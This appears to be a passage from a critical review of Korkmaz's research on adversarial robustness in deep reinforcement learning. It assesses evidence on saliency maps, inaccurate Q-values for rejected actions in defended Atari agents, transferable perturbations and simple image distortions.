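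Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Breakout by adding up the saliency within each object on the screen. The bricks received about 60% of it in agents trained with DQN and about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. When they changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN agents' scores fell almost to zero during training, while the A2C and PPO agents played as before. Changing the score display and the wall, which none of the agents relied on much, had no measurable effect.

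The same test would work for Korkmaz's maps. In BankHeist, one could alter the fuel gauge and compare how many points each agent loses. In RoadRunner, one could alter the defended agent's column and the ordinary agent's rows in turn. If each agent lost points only when the bright area on its own map was altered, the evidence for a shift in sensitivity would be much stronger.

Beylier and colleagues also trained ten agents with each algorithm. In all four games they studied, agents trained with the same algorithm had more similar saliency profiles than agents trained with different ones. A training method can thus consistently affect what agents depend on, which makes Korkmaz's hypothesis more credible. But Korkmaz shows only one pair of KMAPs for each game and doesn't report how much the results vary between separately trained agents, so the column in RoadRunner could be peculiar to one network.

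Researchers still have no known correct answers against which to check such maps. Greydanus and colleagues came closest by adding pixels to the screen that encoded an expert's next move and training agents to predict that move. Their maps highlighted those pixels. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues could verify a map. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console as a program that supplies gradients and reproduces 64 games exactly, so that researchers can test explanation methods on a complex system whose workings they know. However, this only covers the workings of the console, and those of a trained agent remain unknown. Researchers could at least test KMAP by adding such pixels for one ordinary and one defended agent.

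Another weakness of KMAP is that it measures the loss from each changed decision using the agent's own Q-values, including those of actions the agent would normally reject. SA-DDQN's penalty acts directly on the gaps between these values, so a score of 0.5 may not mean the same loss for a defended agent as for an ordinary one.

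## What robust training does to the agent's other choices, and the research that followed

SA-DDQN's training penalty keeps the agent's top-ranked action in first place but does nothing to keep the other actions in the right order. In *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, a 2021 workshop paper at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, Korkmaz asked whether the Q-values of those other actions become less accurate.

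### Forcing the agent off its first choice

Korkmaz let trained agents play Atari games but made them take their second-ranked action in some share of the states. The measure of damage is the performance drop:

P = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − minimum score)

P is 0 if the agent's score doesn't drop and 1 if it falls to the lowest the game allows. Over 10 episodes, SA-DDQN agents had a higher P than ordinary DDQN agents. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent's P stayed at or below 0.55 even when Korkmaz overrode a large share of its choices. Korkmaz concluded that the ordinary agent estimates the value of the actions it rejects more accurately than the SA-DDQN agent does.

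A large drop doesn't by itself mean the estimates are wrong. If a network correctly assigns a value of 10 to its best action and 4 to its second-best, forcing the agent to take the second will cause a large drop. Another network might correctly assign values of 10 and 9.9, in which case the drop will be very small. A direct test of accuracy would compare the drop predicted from the Q-values with the actual drop.

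Korkmaz's inference is stronger if both agents play the same game equally well, with the same available actions. Taking the second-best action in a given state should then lower both agents' scores by about the same amount, so an agent that loses more has probably overlooked a better alternative. SA-DDQN's penalty could cause this. Atari games often have near-duplicate actions, such as "left" and "left and fire" in RoadRunner. The penalty trains the agent to value its top action clearly above every other, including a duplicate that is just as good, so training may push the duplicate's estimated value below those of worse actions. But Korkmaz doesn't state in the 2021 paper whether both agents had the same set of actions. If the defended agent had fewer duplicates, taking its second choice would lower its score more even if its value estimates were perfect.

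*How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2026) added a more informative test, which forces the agent to take the action with the lowest Q-value. "Counterfactual" here refers to the actions the agent could have taken but didn't. The table gives the average drop as the share of states in which the agent's action is overridden goes from none to all. The defended agent is presumably SA-DDQN, since Korkmaz reports two other defences separately.

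| Game | Second-best, defended | Second-best, ordinary | Worst, defended | Worst, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.449 | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.398 |
| RoadRunner | 0.414 | 0.247 | 0.345 | 0.393 |
| Freeway | 0.351 | 0.302 | 0.241 | 0.311 |

In all three games, the defended agent loses more when it takes the action it ranks second-best than when it takes the one it ranks worst. Correct Q-values would be unlikely to produce that result, so it answers the objection well. The ordinary agent ranks the two actions correctly in BankHeist and RoadRunner, while in Freeway the difference between them is within the margin of error.

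Korkmaz describes the defended agent's values for rejected actions as random. If they were, forcing either of the two actions would reduce performance equally on average, but forcing the supposed second-best consistently reduces it more. Either something is reversing the order of the values, or the test is biased toward one of the actions. Q-values estimate the return when the agent plays well after the forced action, whereas the averages in the table include games in which the agent deviates in most states. Forcing an action in only one state per game would remove this mismatch.

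Korkmaz found similar patterns with two newer defences. One is RADIAL, which Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2021). For each action, RADIAL calculates the range of values the network could output under any permitted perturbation, then penalises overlap between the chosen action's range and those of its rivals. It gives little weight to rivals with nearly the same Q-value, because switching to an equally good action does no harm. Even so, in Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, the RADIAL agent in RoadRunner loses far more performance than the ordinary agent when it takes its second-best action, and less when it takes its worst.

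The defended agents also give their best actions higher Q-values than ordinary agents do, although both score about the same. Korkmaz takes this as evidence of overestimation. It probably is, if both trained with the same discount and reward scale, but comparing the Q-values with the rewards the agents went on to collect would settle the question. The defended agents also have a wider gap between the Q-values of their best and second-best actions, which earlier researchers had suggested reduces overestimation.

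Korkmaz also argues that ordinary reinforcement learning resembles human decision-making in tracking the value of rejected options. Brain-scan studies have found regions that do this in people. The experiments don't compare the agents' values with human ones, so this is an analogy, and the evidence about Q-values doesn't depend on it.

### Proofs about linear agents

The 2026 paper also includes two proofs that robustness can conflict with accurate values. Both are about linear Q-functions, which calculate values as weighted sums of a state's features. Each proof shows that the conflict occurs in at least one decision problem, but not how common such problems are.

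One proof uses two states a distance of 1 apart. In state 1, action A is worth ε/10 and action B is worth 0, where ε is the size of the permitted perturbation. In state 2, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 1. With ε = 0.1, A is worth 0.01 more than B in state 1. A linear function that matches all four values changes at a constant rate between the two states, so B's value exceeds A's beyond a distance of about 0.048 from state 1. That is within the permitted 0.1, so this agent can't be both accurate and robust. Korkmaz gives a robust alternative that values A and B in state 1 at 0.8 and 0.7, which overestimates A by a factor of 80.

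A much smaller error would also make the agent robust along the line between the states. If A stays at 0.01 and B drops from 0 to −0.013, B overtakes A only at a distance of 0.103, and no value is overestimated. A non-linear network could match all four values exactly and remain nearly flat around each state. The proof therefore shows that some linear agents must give up a little accuracy, but not that robust training has to inflate values.

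The other proof concerns the training penalty. In one example that meets its conditions, the discount is 0.99, ε = 0.1, and three actions are worth 1, 0.10 and 0.09. If the network instead values them at 1.10, 0.09 and 0.099, it overestimates the best action and reverses the order of the other two. These errors add less than 0.01 to the ordinary training loss but lower the penalty by 0.17, so training will favor the wrong values over the right ones.

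But this proof applies only to a penalty with no lower limit, and SA-DDQN's penalty stops falling once the best action leads by a constant c. With the correct values in the example, the best action already leads by 0.76 under the worst perturbation. If c is below 0.76, the wrong values no longer reduce the penalty, and the correct ones give a lower training loss.

The other newer defence that Korkmaz tested comes from *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues. They assume that small perturbations don't change which action is truly best, and prove that one policy can then be both optimal and robust. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2020 that in some cases no single policy is best in every state, and the assumption excludes those cases. Their result doesn't contradict Korkmaz's proofs, because a policy can choose the right action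 in every state even if its Q-values are inaccurate.

Li and colleagues' method trains the network to reduce its largest error instead of its average error. According to Korkmaz's summary, it weights each error by how often the agent visits that state and takes that action. Errors on actions the agent rarely takes therefore count for little. This may be why Korkmaz found the same problem in agents trained this way, even though reducing the largest error ought to help with rejected actions too.

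### One perturbation for many screens

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs* (2022), Korkmaz returned to changes in the image, this time measuring the reward they cost. The paper defines a high-sensitivity direction as a pattern of pixel changes v with this property:

E[R] when the agent sees s + εv ≪ E[R] when it sees s ≈ E[R] when it sees s + εr

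R is the total reward, s is the true screen at each step, and r is a random pattern of the same length as v. Adding a small amount of v must reduce the agent's reward by a large share, while adding the same amount of r must barely reduce it. This requirement excludes the harmless changes of action that count as successes in the Fourier experiment.

A linear agent shows why adding one perturbation direction can mislead an agent on many screens. It scores each action by a weighted sum of the screen's pixels and picks the action with the highest score. Adding a faint copy of one action's weights to the screen raises that action's score by the same amount in every state. If that action is bad in many states, the agent keeps making the same mistake.

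Korkmaz computed a direction from one randomly chosen screen and added it to every screen of another episode, then repeated this with a direction from a different game. For comparison, Korkmaz also computed a new direction for every screen. The search method was a variant of Carlini–Wagner that favours changing fewer pixels. The table gives the share of the possible score loss for ordinary agents.

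| Game | New direction for each screen | One direction, same game | One direction, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 65% | 76% | 50% | 8% |
| RoadRunner | 82% | 96% | 82% | 3% |
| JamesBond | 10% | 61% | 91% | 4% |
| CrazyClimber | 75% | 98% | 99% | 5% |
| TimePilot | 82% | 52% | 31% | 3% |
| Pong | 100% | 100% | 95% | 5% |

Changing every screen in the same direction often does more damage than computing a separate change for each screen. In JamesBond, the single direction keeps pushing the agent towards one action that prevents it from jumping far enough over obstacles. Changes computed for each screen push it towards different actions, which does little harm. The same effect might explain part of the odd result for second-best actions. If a defended agent's second choice is usually the same action while its lowest-ranked action varies, repeatedly forcing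 the second choice could do more harm than forcing the lowest-ranked one, even though the Q-values are in the right order.

How well a direction transfers between games depends on the search method. With the standard Carlini–Wagner method, a direction found in another game still reduced the agents' performance by 92% in RoadRunner and 97% in Pong, but by less than 4% in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot. Some games clearly share sensitive patterns, but these results don't support a general rule.

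Korkmaz also added directions from ordinary agents to the screens of SA-DDQN agents. Directions from the same game reduced the defended agents' performance by 40% in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and 100% in Pong. Directions from another game reduced it by 55%, 24% and 66%, while random noise reduced it by at most 6%. An attacker who can alter what a defended agent sees can thus harm it without access to its network, by training an ordinary agent and using directions from that instead. Korkmaz argues in a blog post on the paper, *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that attackers need much less power than researchers had assumed.

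The Pong result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' certificates, which covered every frame of their test games but only for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. Korkmaz instead limited the total length of the change, so a sparse perturbation can alter a few pixels by far more than that.

Korkmaz concludes that defended and ordinary agents share "the exact same" high-sensitivity directions. That is too strong, because the transfer only shows that defended agents are also sensitive to these directions, and they may be sensitive to others. The conclusion also seems to conflict with the 2021 claim that adversarial training replaces old non-robust features with new ones, though both could be true if training removes some sensitivities, keeps others and adds a few. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is closer to the 2021 view. It traces an agent's unstable directions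 over time and reports that robust training produces a disjoint set, with larger oscillations than ordinary training.

Korkmaz has also worked on detecting attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, a 2023 paper with Brown-Cohen, uses the network's responses to inputs close to an observation to tell whether someone has tampered with that observation.

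### Tilted screens and unseen levels

Computing high-sensitivity directions still requires a trained network. In the 2023 paper on redefining robustness, Korkmaz asked whether simple changes to the image, chosen without knowledge of the agent, could do as much damage. Besides testing brightness, blur and compression, Korkmaz rotated the screen by 1.4 degrees in BankHeist and 3 degrees in Pong, shifted it by one or two pixels, and distorted its perspective by moving the corners up to three pixels. Each of these changes caused at least 98.9% of the possible performance loss in every agent, whether ordinary, SA-DDQN or RADIAL.

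Such complete failure can't show which agent is more robust. Korkmaz bases the claim that ordinary agents are more robust on a different experiment, which varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Over a wide range of settings, the defended agent lost more performance than the ordinary one.

Korkmaz also measured how different the altered screens look, using a distance based on the internal activity of image-recognition networks, which tracks human judgements fairly well. In JamesBond, a change of brightness and contrast had a distance of 0.011 and caused 91% of the possible loss in score, while the Carlini–Wagner perturbation had a distance of 0.262 and caused 45%. The simple changes aren't always subtler, since blur in BankHeist was more noticeable than the Carlini–Wagner perturbation. But limiting the change to each pixel is clearly a poor way to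 define what people won't notice.

SA-DDQN's collapse under uniform brightness shifts may be due to its small training bound of 1/255 rather than a flaw in all adversarial training. In 2022, Wu and Vorobeychik trained agents in stages against increasingly strong attacks, and raised the perturbation that a Pong agent could tolerate from 5/255 to 25/255. A uniform brightness shift of 20/255 is within that larger bound, so an agent that withstands every change of up to 25/255 would also withstand this one. Rotation is a harder problem, because moving a bright object by one pixel on a dark background changes some pixels by far more than 25/255.

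Defenders could also train against such changes directly. Oikarinen and colleagues say RADIAL could easily be extended to rotations and changes of colour or brightness, although their experiments use the usual per-pixel bounds.

Korkmaz's *Adversarial Training Blocks Generalization in Neural Policies* (2021), an earlier workshop version of the study, draws a broader conclusion, predicting that adversarially trained agents will struggle to learn reasonable policies in ProcGen, a set of games that generates new levels so that researchers can test agents on levels not seen in training. Oikarinen and colleagues used ProcGen to test agents trained with RADIAL. These agents were more robust on unseen levels too, and earned high rewards even under PGD attacks of 5/255.

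This counts against the prediction, at least for RADIAL, but it doesn't refute the results on brightness and rotation. Playing a new level drawn in the usual style is a different challenge from playing a familiar level on a tilted screen, and an agent can be good at one kind of generalisation and bad at the other.

Korkmaz's findings on Q-values could also affect how researchers measure robustness. To estimate the worst possible score, Oikarinen and colleagues identify the actions an attacker could force at each step, then make the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. If a defended agent ranks its rejected actions in the wrong order, this procedure may pick a fairly harmless action and make the agent look safer than it is. The myopic attack that Korkmaz devised with Sandberg and Dán has the same weakness because it also relies on the agent's own Q-values.

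Adversarial training has also raised concerns about side effects outside Atari. TechTalks' *Adversarial training reduces safety of neural networks in robots* (2021) covers separate research that found that the training reduced safety in robotics. That research is related evidence, but it does not replicate Korkmaz's experiments.

### Korkmaz's public position on safety

Korkmaz's public statements claim more than the experiments show. The short 2024 overview *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Is Neither Robust nor Safe* disputes what it calls the consensus that adversarial training makes agents robust and safe. Its evidence comes from the heatmaps, the transferred perturbations and the natural image changes, which show that SA-DDQN agents remain vulnerable in important ways. But "not robust" is misleading as a general description of agents that keep nearly their full score under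 attacks that reduce an ordinary agent's score to almost nothing.

Korkmaz's warning about certificates is more persuasive. The 2026 supplement argues that releasing systems with safety guarantees but undiscovered weaknesses could have serious consequences. A user who hears that an agent is "certified robust" may not realise how little the certificate covers. Some researchers who develop defenses share this concern. Oikarinen and colleagues avoid the term "certified defense" because they think it misleadingly suggests that such methods can certify something about unseen data.

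At the 2025 AAAI conference, Korkmaz gave a tutorial on safety in reinforcement learning and large language models. According to its abstract, *AI Safety*, the tutorial was meant to explain why current training methods fall short on safety, robustness and generalisation. The five papers the abstract cites are all Korkmaz's own work on reinforcement learning, so they offer little direct evidence about language models.

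In slides from February 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Security and Safety*, Korkmaz says that much of the field "does not even ask the right research question". The 2026 paper calls for an urgent reconsideration of safety-focused training and for researchers to be open about its drawbacks. They could start by reporting, alongside scores under attack, how a defended agent performs when the screen is dimmer or slightly tilted, and how much its performance drops when it has to take its second-choice action.
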